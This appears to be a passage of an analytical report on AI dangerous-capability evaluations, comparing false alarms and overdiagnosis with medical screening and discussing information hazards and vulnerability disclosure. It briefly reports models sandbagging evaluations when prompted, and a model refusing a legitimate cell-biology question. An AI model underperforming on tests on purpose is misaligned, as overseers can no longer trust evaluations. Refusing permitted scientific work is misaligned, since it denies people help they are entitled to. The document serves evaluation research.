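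This is right if "show" means "prove", but a clean result can still be good evidence against danger. In the release example, a clean result from a test with 80% sensitivity cuts the probability of danger from 2% to about 0.5%. If poor elicitation lowers the sensitivity to 40%, the same result cuts it only to 1.3%. The main difficulty is that evaluators don't know how sensitive their test was.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse, because they would only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions that don't refuse, but they lose most of these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Even without the weights, a government's hackers may be better than the evaluators at getting dangerous help out of the model.

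The evidence suggests that ordinary tests miss a fair amount of what models can do. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffolding for one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as much computing to reach a given score. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices got less from the models than they could have.

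A model might also fail an evaluation on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but by late 2025 it had not detected one doing so unprompted.

An evaluation may overstate the danger because nobody is defending the test network, and the same evaluation may also understate the model's ability because the scaffolding is poor. These errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

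Automated marking also introduces errors. Jin and colleagues compared an AI judge with three human experts on chemical and biological tests. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the models' harmful answers about 18 points more severely than the experts did, which would cause false alarms. It also rated the models' resistance to persistent users about 24 points higher, which would hide hazards. The judge ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts, so its scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one has crossed a threshold.

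### Two decisions made under uncertainty

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It at first published only the smallest of four versions, citing concerns about fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

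OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it warned of did not appear, so people often call the warning a false alarm. Nine months without much misuse of the smaller versions is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything at once. A reasonable policy of withholding possibly dangerous models will often delay harmless ones.

The delay did little harm, because researchers could use the smaller versions in the meantime, and some of them studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. It also didn't protect people for long, because two graduates of Brown University published their own model of about the same size in August. The most lasting harm may have been to OpenAI's credibility, since critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and people who remember one apparent false alarm may take the next warning less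 seriously.

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or chemical weapons. In a small company trial, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that the model gave the novices notable help, and that this contributed to the Level 3 designation.

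Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It turned on filters that block answers about such weapons, strengthened security against theft of the weights, and released the model.

The later laboratory trial suggests this may have been a false alarm. Participants could use models including Opus 4, without filters, and did no better overall. But the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and it tested laboratory skills rather than the whole route to a weapon. Anthropic's decision also didn't depend on the alarm being correct.

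If a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness by 0.5 units and prevents 90 of the 100 units of harm, it is worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.6%. A developer that puts the risk at 2% should therefore add it without waiting for a positive result. Being unable to rule out danger is a good enough reason to add a safeguard with such a small drawback, but it may be a poor reason to withhold a model, which in this example requires a probability above 5%.

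Safeguards can block legitimate scientific questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology (2026)* describes a researcher asking several models how a chemical used in medical diagnosis breaks open human cells. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while open-weight models gave answers that an expert graded at up to 85%. A refusal like this inconveniences the scientist and may lead them to use models with weaker protections.

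### The cost of each error without a safeguard

If a developer has a targeted safeguard, it can easily correct a false alarm or tolerate it. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon responded to its radiological finding by training the model not to give the specific kinds of help it had given and by updating its content filters. The protected model then scored below the study's thresholds. If the original finding was a false positive, the public lost little more than some answers about radiation.

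When no adequate safeguard exists, the developer can respond to a false alarm only with blunt measures, such as withholding the model from everyone. In the release example, this raises the loss from each false alarm from 0.5 units to 5. A missed hazard still causes a loss of 95 units, 19 times as much, so the developer should tolerate many false alarms to avoid one miss.

This changes if withholding doesn't work well. If a rival is close behind, so that withholding prevents only 40 units of harm, a missed hazard is only seven times as bad as a false alarm. Withholding is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds 12.5%, and the value of the test falls from 1.03 to 0.07. If the test's specificity dropped from 90% to 88%, the test would be worth nothing.

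A detection-only result therefore needs a more accurate test than a result the developer can fix. To improve accuracy, the developer can retest every flagged model. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 13 of the 16 dangerous models and 10 of the 98 harmless ones will fail both. The chance that a twice-flagged model is dangerous rises to 57%, and the two tests together are worth about 0.40 units even with a rival close behind. But missed hazards also rise, from four to about seven per 1,000 models.

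The mistakes may not be independent, though. Two sets of virology questions will probably be wrong about the same models, because both leave out the laboratory work. A question set followed by a laboratory trial would work much better. The developer would have to hold the model back during the trial, but a temporary delay is a smaller loss than withholding the model for good.

A missed hazard is worse when nobody can correct it later, as with open weights. A test accurate enough to justify a closed release may therefore not be accurate enough to justify an open release of the same model.

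False alarms also do less harm when the response is useful anyway. If an evaluation wrongly suggests that a model can break into hospital networks, and hospitals fix their software as a result, they will still be better protected against human attackers. Building safeguards early has a similar advantage. METR points out that recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and recommends starting work on them before a trial shows they are necessary. A developer that does this may spend money on filters it doesn't need, but it will have a better option than withholding the model when the next alarm comes.

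## Overdiagnosis: real findings that would never cause harm

Even a perfectly accurate test could lead doctors to operate on people who didn't need it, because some cancers stop growing or grow so slowly that the patient would never have noticed them. *Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would otherwise never have caused symptoms or death.

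A real cancer can be harmless because it never progresses, or because the patient dies of something else first. The second case depends on the patient as much as on the tumour. Even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if doctors find it while it is tiny, in someone who has only a year to live.

Overdiagnosis is different from a false positive. If a screening test gives a false positive, a biopsy will show no cancer. An overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that a pathologist would correctly call cancer, so repeating the test or using a better one will only confirm the diagnosis.

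Overdiagnosis also differs from overtreatment, which is treatment that does the patient no good. Overdiagnosis usually leads to overtreatment, but a doctor can leave a harmless cancer alone or overtreat a dangerous one by doing a bigger operation than necessary.

Lead-time bias is a statistical error that makes screening look better than it is. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If he goes to a doctor with symptoms at 67, he survives three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 62, he survives eight, although he dies on the same day. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* explains that the "disease clock" starts earlier.

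Overdiagnosis also inflates survival rates, by adding people who were never going to die of the disease. If 50 of 100 patients die and screening adds 100 harmless cases, the survival rate rises from 50% to 75%, even though the same 50 people die. Researchers avoid both errors by measuring deaths in the whole population instead of survival among patients.

Lead time and overdiagnosis are closely related, though. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) counts a patient as overdiagnosed if the lead time is longer than the rest of their life.

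### Why one patient cannot reveal it

A doctor who finds a small tumour cannot tell whether it will ever cause harm. Welch and Black point out that the only way to be sure it was harmless is to leave the patient untreated until they die of another cause. Doctors treat nearly everyone, so they cannot tell whether a patient who stays well was cured or was never in danger.

Overdiagnosis becomes visible when researchers compare large groups. The best evidence comes from randomised trials with long follow-up:

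1. Researchers screen one group and leave a similar group alone.
2. The screened group has more diagnoses at first, partly because screening finds some cancers early.
3. After screening stops, the other group should catch up as its cancers begin to cause symptoms.
4. If it never catches up, the remaining excess consists of cancers that would not have come to light.

After ten years of a mammography trial in Malmö, Sweden, doctors had found 741 breast cancers in the screened group and 591 in the control group. Over the next 15 years, the gap of 150 shrank only to 115. From the remaining gap, Welch and Black estimate that about 24% of the roughly 477 cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. They put the share at about 51% in a trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests for lung cancer, which is surprising for a disease that usually kills quickly.

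Autopsies show that harmless cancers are common. Pathologists sliced the thyroid glands of 101 Finnish adults at autopsy and found cancer in 36%. They estimated that with thin enough slices the figure would approach 100%. The lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread, is only about 0.1%.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became very common. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from it had stayed about the same. Ahn, Kim and Welch concluded that the increase was overdiagnosis.

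About 90% of the 434,228 people diagnosed between 2005 and 2018 had all or part of the thyroid removed. Most people who have the operation need hormone tablets for life. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 of these operations. In 11% of cases the patient's parathyroid glands, which control blood calcium, no longer worked properly, and in 2% a vocal cord was paralysed.

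Thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea fell by about 45% between 2012 and 2015, after experts publicly criticised the scans. Researchers could then check whether finding fewer cancers did harm. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that the death rate among patients rose from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. They worry that doctors may now be missing some dangerous cases.

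Part of this rise in the death rate among patients is probably due to harmless cases dropping out of the count, which spreads the same number of deaths over fewer patients. But a 45% fall in diagnoses would multiply the rate by only about 1.8, and it rose by a factor of about 3.6. Some of the rest may come from the shorter follow-up of recent patients, since the most aggressive cancers kill early. Studies of the whole population found that deaths from thyroid cancer kept falling after diagnoses dropped, so doctors are probably missing few dangerous cases, if any.

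### Neuroblastoma in Japan, Quebec and Germany

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer of the nervous system. Most of the tumours release chemicals that show up in urine, so babies can be tested with a urine sample. Kyoto began screening in 1973, and survival among its neuroblastoma patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2%, according to *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016). Japan extended the programme to the whole country in the mid-1980s.

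*Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) summarises two controlled studies that later checked whether screening saved lives. Quebec offered the test to about 500,000 babies at three weeks and six months. Doctors diagnosed 118 cases, compared with an expected 55 or so. By age nine, 4.8 per 100,000 of these children had died of the disease, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in areas without screening. Germany offered the test at age one in six states and used the other ten as controls. Diagnoses doubled there too, and deaths were 3.5 per 100,000 with screening and 3.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

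Screening mostly found tumours that would have disappeared by themselves or responded to mild treatment. The deadly ones often grew too fast for the test to catch, or did not release the chemicals it measured. Some Japanese doctors already suspected this and had offered 17 couples the option to leave their baby's small tumour alone. Eleven accepted, and all 11 tumours shrank.

Japan stopped the programme after these results, but not everyone agreed. Hisashige (2014), in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, compared 3.7 million screened Japanese children with 600,000 unscreened ones. By age six, neuroblastoma had killed about 15 per million of the screened children and 33 per million of the unscreened. Hisashige also objects that Quebec used a less accurate test than Japan's.

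The German study, however, used the more accurate test and found no benefit either. The Japanese comparison rests on only 17 deaths among unscreened children, and the few families who skipped the test may have differed in other ways. Researchers on a similar Japanese study could not check whether unscreened children also died more often of other causes, because the health ministry would not let them use the death certificates. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) found no rise in deaths in Osaka after screening ended. The evidence favours stopping, though deaths are so rare that a small benefit is hard to rule out.

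The United States and Canada waited for the Quebec results before deciding whether to screen. Woods cites an estimate that waiting spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment.

### Prostate cancer

The European prostate trial shows that a test can overdiagnose many people and still save lives. It randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to receive either repeated offers of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) or no invitation. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results after a median of 23 years. The invited men were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer and had 30% more diagnoses of it. Screening prevented one prostate cancer death for every 456 men invited, or one for every 12 additional men diagnosed.

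These figures have improved with time. After 16 years, screening had prevented one death for every 628 men invited and every 18 diagnosed. An early report had found 70% more diagnoses in the screened group, but much of that excess was lead time. Treating all of it as overdiagnosis would have greatly overstated the problem.

False positives were also common. About 16% of men had a raised PSA level at their first test, and biopsies found cancer in only 24% of those men, according to Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025). The other 76% soon learned that their result was a false positive. Men with harmless cancers never learned that their cancers were harmless, and many will believe that screening saved their lives.

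### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on what researchers count. *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2025) modelled screening for abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast, which sometimes develop into invasive cancer. In one simulated population, estimates ranged from 18% to 94% depending on the definition of overdiagnosis. The researchers' preferred estimate was 20%. The figure was far higher when they counted only cases found by screening, because that leaves out cases that would otherwise have turned up later.

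Estimates of overdiagnosis also depend on the denominator. In the Malmö trial, the 115 extra cancers were 24% of those found by screening but 16% of all cancers in the screened group. Estimates also vary by method. Researchers can count the excess diagnoses directly, or they can estimate lead times and work out how many patients would have died before their cancer would otherwise have been diagnosed. The two methods have often produced widely different estimates, though Vratanar and Pohar Perme got 36% and 33% when they applied both to breast screening in Slovenia.

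National statistics are weaker evidence than trials because, as *LDCT screening for lung cancer in East Asian never-smokers* (2026) points out, deaths also depend on treatment. If a disease became more common while treatment improved, diagnoses could rise and deaths stay flat without any overdiagnosis. This objection is reasonable where treatment has improved a lot, but it can hardly explain a fifteenfold rise.

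Some of the dispute is about values. A tumour that causes mild discomfort at 90 has progressed, but many people would still rather not have known about it at 60. Hofmann, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Authors’ reply to Grundtvig Gram et al*, argue that how little a condition must progress for its diagnosis to count as overdiagnosis is a value judgment, which patients and the public should help to make.

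### Whether evaluators can overdiagnose a capability

Evaluators overdiagnose a capability when they correctly find it in a model but it would never have led to harm, even if nobody had acted on the finding. This could happen because nobody with bad intentions uses the model that way, or because the other steps of an attack stay too hard. It could also happen because the developer retires the model before anyone misuses it, much as an old man may die of a heart attack before his prostate cancer spreads.

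Overdiagnosis is likely to be common, because a very capable model can still be unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose a model gives perfect written advice on making a pathogen. To use invented figures, suppose also that 20 people a year would like to use such advice, that one in 100 of them could manage the laboratory work, and that one in ten would choose this model. The chance of an attack is then about 2% a year, and companies replace most models within a few years.

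GPT-2 is probably the nearest thing to a known case, though the staged release may have prevented some harm.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators can often elicit a dangerous capability simply because the model has become more capable in general. The real concern, it argues, is often what the model tends to do or how easily people can access the capability in practice.

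As in medicine, the number of overdiagnoses depends on how the condition is defined. If any clear explanation of uranium enrichment counts as a dangerous capability, evaluators will overdiagnose constantly. Under the stricter CSIS definition, the same result would be a false positive, because the explanation doesn't remove the attacker's real obstacle. A stricter definition reclassifies some harmless findings as false positives, but it can't eliminate cases where the model would help an attacker but no attacker tries to use it.

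The main reply is that preventing one disaster can justify withholding many harmless models. Suppose evaluators correctly find a capability in 100 models like the one in the release example, but 90 of the findings are overdiagnoses. Withholding all 100 models gives up 450 units of benefit from the harmless ones and avoids a net loss of 950 units from the other ten, so withholding is still the right policy. The table shows how much overdiagnosis a developer should tolerate before it stops withholding flagged models.

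| Situation | Harm that withholding prevents when a model would have been misused | Highest tolerable share of overdiagnosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| The original release example | 100 units | 95% |
| A rival will soon catch up | 40 units | 87.5% |
| The harm would be catastrophic | 10,000 units | 99.95% |

Doctors rarely face numbers like those in the last row, because an untreated cancer kills at most one person. But overdiagnosis can still change the decision, as the second row shows. With 90% overdiagnosis and a rival close behind, withholding gives up the same 450 units and avoids only 350, so the developer should release the models.

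AI evaluators are in a much worse position than doctors to estimate what share of real findings would never cause harm. Doctors learned about harmless cancers from autopsies, control groups and patients who went untreated. Poelhekken and colleagues note that doctors always treat the breast condition in their study, so nobody can see how it would have developed without treatment. A developer that withholds every flagged model similarly can't see whether those models would have caused harm.

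Released models provide some evidence, but not much. Suppose 30 models with a certain capability have been public for years and none has led to a disaster. That record is still statistically compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per model, about twice the level at which the developer in the release example should withhold a model. Evaluators could also do something like an autopsy by retesting old public models with modern tools and counting the capabilities that nobody seems to have misused. This would be fairly cheap, but it would miss unreported harm, and attackers may have left a capability alone only because they didn't know about it.

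Treating each model as a separate patient can also understate the risk. A tumour dies with the patient, but a new model usually has the capabilities of the one before it, often at a lower price. If each model has a 2% chance of being misused, the chance that at least one of 20 successive models is misused is about 33%. Evaluators would have overdiagnosed about 98% of the models, but the first finding would still have been an early warning of that 33% risk.

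This is a good argument for acting on the finding in some way, but a weak one for withholding the first model. Withholding it does nothing about the other 19, while hospitals that repair their software are better protected against all of them. The same result can be an overdiagnosis for the developer deciding on a release and a useful warning for the hospitals.

### What remains when there is no treatment

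Most of the harm from overdiagnosis in medicine comes from treatment. An ultrasound scan of the neck is harmless, but the surgery that followed damaged people's vocal cords. If a disease has no treatment, this part of the harm disappears.

Some harm remains. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025) describes how the label alone turns a healthy person into a patient, with fear, sometimes stigma, and possible trouble getting insurance. More tests usually follow. On the other hand, some people want to know anyway, as with Huntington's disease, and PHG Foundation's *My healthy future* questions whether such people are overdiagnosed at all. So overdiagnosis is a weaker objection to screening for an untreatable disease than it is to screening for a treatable one. (The benefit of early treatment disappears too, of course.)

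The lack of a mitigation makes overdiagnosis more harmful in AI, although it makes it less harmful in medicine. After a detection-only result, the developer has no adequate safeguard to apply but can always withhold an unreleased model. That is a drastic treatment, like removing the whole thyroid because nobody knows how to do a smaller operation. As with a false alarm, the public loses much more than it would if the developer had a targeted safeguard.

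Withholding a model over a capability that no one would have misused mostly hurts customers who had no part in the test. A model that can find flaws in hospital software can help the hospital's own engineers as well as criminals. If no criminal would have used the model, withholding it only leaves the flaws in place for longer.

The loss depends on the length of the delay. In the release example, withholding a model permanently gives up all 5 units of benefit. If the model would have been useful for two years, with its benefits spread evenly over that time, a two-month delay gives up only about 0.4 units. A developer that suspects overdiagnosis but isn't sure should therefore prefer a short delay with a fixed review date.

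If the weights are already public, the direct harm of overdiagnosis is mostly the money defenders spend on repairs they didn't need. Calling the model dangerous may also drive away customers and worry the public.

Overdiagnosis can also damage trust in the evaluators. People who hear that a model is dangerous and then see nothing happen will probably think the test was wrong, even if it was right about the capability. Leicht warns that if alarming results have no effect on releases, the field will lose credibility and be accused of having "cried wolf". Leicht suggests that evaluators say whether a result is a reason to worry about this model or about where the technology is heading, and recommend what to do about it. Making that distinction would help with overdiagnosis, because a warning about future models isn't refuted when the current one turns out to be harmless.

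Overdiagnosis tends to make medical tests more popular. In *You can't test your way to health*, Welch describes grateful "cancer survivors" who promote screening although their cancers were often never going to hurt them. Similarly, a developer that withholds a harmless model may credit its own caution when no attack follows. The lack of an attack is weak evidence either way, and people will tend to interpret it as support for the decision they made.

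### Active surveillance

Doctors can reduce the harm of overdiagnosis without giving up the test. Under active surveillance, they leave a low-risk cancer alone, check it regularly, and treat it only if it grows. The Japanese parents who left their babies' tumours alone were trying an early version of this.

Welch and Black recommend wider use of growth as a threshold for acting on a finding. When a scan shows a small spot on a lung, for example, doctors already wait to see whether it grows before they take a biopsy. In a study of 53 kidney tumours, 40% took more than two years to double in volume and another 14% shrank, so doctors often had plenty of time to watch them. South Korean doctors have also become more cautious about surgery. The share of thyroid patients who had no operation rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9% in 2018.

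Surveillance also has drawbacks. The patient still has the diagnosis, repeated tests are unpleasant and can be risky, and many people eventually choose treatment anyway.

The equivalent for AI would be to release a model with a low-risk finding through the developer's own service, watch for misuse, retest it on a schedule, and restrict or withdraw it if the risk grows. The risk can grow even if the model's weights stay the same. Better tools around the model can quickly make it better at hacking. Other steps in an attack can also become easier, for instance if a company starts selling a laboratory service that novices couldn't get before.

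Effective monitoring greatly widens the range of models that a developer can release. Suppose monitoring would catch misuse early enough to prevent 80 of the 100 units of harm. Releasing the model is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is below 25%, compared with 5% without monitoring. If monitoring would prevent only 30 units, the limit is about 7%, so weak monitoring is not much better than none.

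Surveillance works for slow-growing cancers because the doctor can see when the cancer changes and treatment still works afterwards. A developer can often see signs of cyberattacks too, because criminals usually try many small attacks and some of them show up in the requests the developer receives. Biological attacks are harder to see. A person might ask a few innocent-looking questions and then do the rest of the work in a laboratory, where the developer can't see it, so the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

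The second condition requires the developer to keep control of the model, which rules out open weights. Evaluators can still retest an open model and warn defenders about what they find, but nobody could withdraw the model if a finding became dangerous.

Closer monitoring will also turn up more findings. *How precision medicine and screening with big data could increase overdiagnosis* (Vogt, Green and colleagues, 2019) warns that continually measuring many things about the body carries a high risk of overdiagnosis. A developer that retests a model every month for dozens of capabilities will probably find some that are real but have no practical importance. It can limit the problem by deciding in advance how much a capability must grow, and which obstacle to an attack it must remove, to justify restricting the model.

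## Information hazards in evaluation results

Frequent retesting also gives a developer more findings to store and share, some of which could help an attacker. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

### The kinds that matter for evaluations

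Bostrom lists about 30 kinds of information hazard. A data hazard is specific information that someone could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person could turn into something dangerous without further help. Showing that something is possible may be enough, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that may already be public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, so a warning about the best ones saves them a long search.

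Results can also help competitors. Bostrom uses the term "competitiveness hazard" for information that strengthens a rival, who may mean no harm. When an AI company announces that its model has a new hacking ability, other companies learn that the ability is achievable. Customers and investors may also conclude from the announcement that the company is ahead.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases in which concern about a weapon apparently made someone want it. Japan took the Western powers' renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that they thought the weapons were useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

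Lewis and colleagues discuss Al-Qaeda in only one sentence, based on a magazine article, and the group might have become interested anyway. But warnings could plausibly prompt such interest, even without technical detail. Warnings also lead governments to prepare, so this doesn't mean officials should have kept quiet.

How dangerous a piece of information is depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are a few skilled organisations, they probably know the easily discovered facts already, so publishing those facts mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most might never have worked out even an easy fact. AI developers worry a lot about novices, so "anyone could have found this out" is often a weak reason for them to publish.

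### Four things an evaluation can leak

An evaluation can reveal that a capability exists, how the evaluators drew it out, what test materials they used, and what harmful output the model produced.

The existence of a capability is usually the safest finding to publish. If the model is unreleased, outsiders can't use it, though thieves learn that its weights are worth stealing. If the model is public and lacks adequate safeguards, attackers learn which model to try, and the announcement may do harm until defenders have prepared. More detail increases the risk. Naming a vulnerable hospital system narrows an attacker's search much more than saying that a model can find flaws in common software.

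Publishing a general description of the elicitation is mostly harmless, and readers need it to judge the result. For example, evaluators might report that they used a low-refusal version of the model with web search and several attempts per question. Publishing a working jailbreak is much more dangerous, because anyone can use it on the public model until the developer blocks it, and it may also work on other companies' models.

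Sometimes the elicitation is so simple that there is little to hide. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Anthropic used to find software flaws. The researchers put each program in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, and a final copy checked the reports. Anyone with a similar model would probably try something like this first.

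Test materials can be dangerous if the questions list the points where attackers usually fail and the marking guide explains how to get past them. Publishing them also spoils the test, because future models may train on the answers and score well from memory. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model look for software flaws that nobody had found. But each success revealed a real flaw in software people were using, so the better test produced more dangerous output. Developers can publish a few sample questions about harmless procedures and keep the rest private.

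The harmful output itself is a data hazard, and usually the most dangerous thing to leak. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an exercise at a small drug company whose researchers normally used a model to design medicines and avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had the model look for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it proposed thousands, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and left the list out of their published warning. The exercise showed that misusing such a tool might take little effort, but it did not show whether the new molecules would work as weapons.

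A toxic molecule can't be patched like a software flaw, which stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Evaluators should therefore often delete outputs that identify toxic molecules, or use a harmless proxy to avoid producing them.

Lewis and colleagues suggest identifying the information that a bad actor would find hardest to get, because a result that supplies it does the most damage. What is hardest to get can change over time. For example, a genetic sequence becomes more dangerous as it gets easier to build an organism from it. A developer can't take back a published result, so it has to consider how people could use it years later.

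### How software security handles unpatched flaws

Security researchers have long had to decide what to do with dangerous findings that nobody has fixed yet. Their usual method is coordinated disclosure, whose standard timetable Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes:

1. The finder privately tells the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers get a fixed period, conventionally 90 days, to release a fix, or "patch".
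3. If they release a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 days for users to install it and then publishes the details.
4. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder publishes anyway.

The economic argument for step 4 is that a software company bears only part of the harm its flaws cause, so without a deadline it may take too long to fix them. Publication is also risky, because attackers can read it too.

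Suppose a company can fix a flaw in one month by spending 3 units, or in six months by spending 1. While the flaw stays secret, attackers who discover it independently do an expected 1 unit of harm a month, and the company bears a fifth of that harm. The quick fix costs the company 3.2 units and the slow one costs it 2.2, so it chooses the slow one. The combined cost to the company and everyone else is 4 units for the quick fix and 7 for the slow one.

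Suppose the finder will publish after three months, and that publishing would raise the expected harm to 10 units a month. The slow fix would allow 33 units of harm and raise the company's own cost to 7.6 units, so the company chooses the quick fix and the finder never has to publish an unpatched flaw. But if the company cannot fix the flaw in less than six months, publishing at the deadline raises the harm from 6 units to 33.

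Some evidence suggests that deadlines make software companies produce patches faster. A manager at HP, which then ran the Zero Day Initiative, told eWEEK that nine years of the initiative's data showed this effect. The initiative cut its own deadline from 180 days to 120. But the programme favours deadlines, and other things may also have sped up the patches. Microsoft objected that faster is not always better. According to Tech Brew, Google published a flaw in 2015 before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

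An outside evaluator could set a similar deadline for an AI developer that knows how to protect its model but keeps postponing the work. If nobody knows how to protect the model, a deadline can't produce a fix, and publishing the details when it expires would mostly help attackers.

### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

Anthropic used coordinated disclosure when Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners, found thousands of flaws in widely used software. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. They gave full details of a few patched flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They described others only in general terms, and admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

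Anthropic published hashes of several withheld reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but changing even one character of the document would change the hash. When Anthropic eventually publishes a report, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not altered the report since publishing the hash.

*About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic now reveals each flaw in stages. Before the maintainers know about a flaw, the public sees only the hash and its date. Once Anthropic has sent them the report, the public can also see the flaw's severity. The name of the software appears only when the disclosure period ends.

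Checking and fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By 22 May, according to Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. By then, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

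Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) gives maintainers 30 days for serious flaws instead of 90, and 45 days for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's main reason is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time.

In the earlier example, suppose rediscovery raises the expected harm of a secret flaw from 1 unit a month to 8. Publication then adds only 2 units a month instead of 9, while a slow patch does much more harm than before. Anthropic gave no figure for how often rediscovery happens. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that rediscovery does happen.

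Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes exceptions to the new deadlines. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days, and the target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will also agree on a separate timetable for flaws that are hard to fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

Anthropic has not always kept to its disclosure deadlines. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still secret after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that were overdue for publication. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already passed the 90-day limit. Waiting may have protected users, but maintainers have less reason to hurry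 when they see deadlines pass without consequences.

### Publicity and competition

A frightening result can be good for business, because a model that can break into computers is probably also useful for defending them. Leicht adds that developers decide which results to feature and which evaluators get access, so people may suspect that the results are publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project, which is Anthropic's programme for its Mythos partners, a "fantastic PR move". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws.

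There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's previous model at exploiting flaws. Given the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic also reports that UK AISI found Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. Neither result measures how many flaws other companies' models could find, so Schneier could still be right about that. The publicity is a weak argument against testing, though it is a reason to have outsiders check a developer's results.

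The evidence that such results speed up competitors is weaker. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and Mistral were offering counterparts to Mythos to large organisations that feared missing out. The news about Mythos probably increased demand for such models. But training a frontier model takes months, so these companies had probably started training theirs before the announcement.

The announcement also gave rivals little technical help. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other companies were already working on those improvements. A result that revealed an unexpected training method would help them much more.

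### Not testing, or restricting the results

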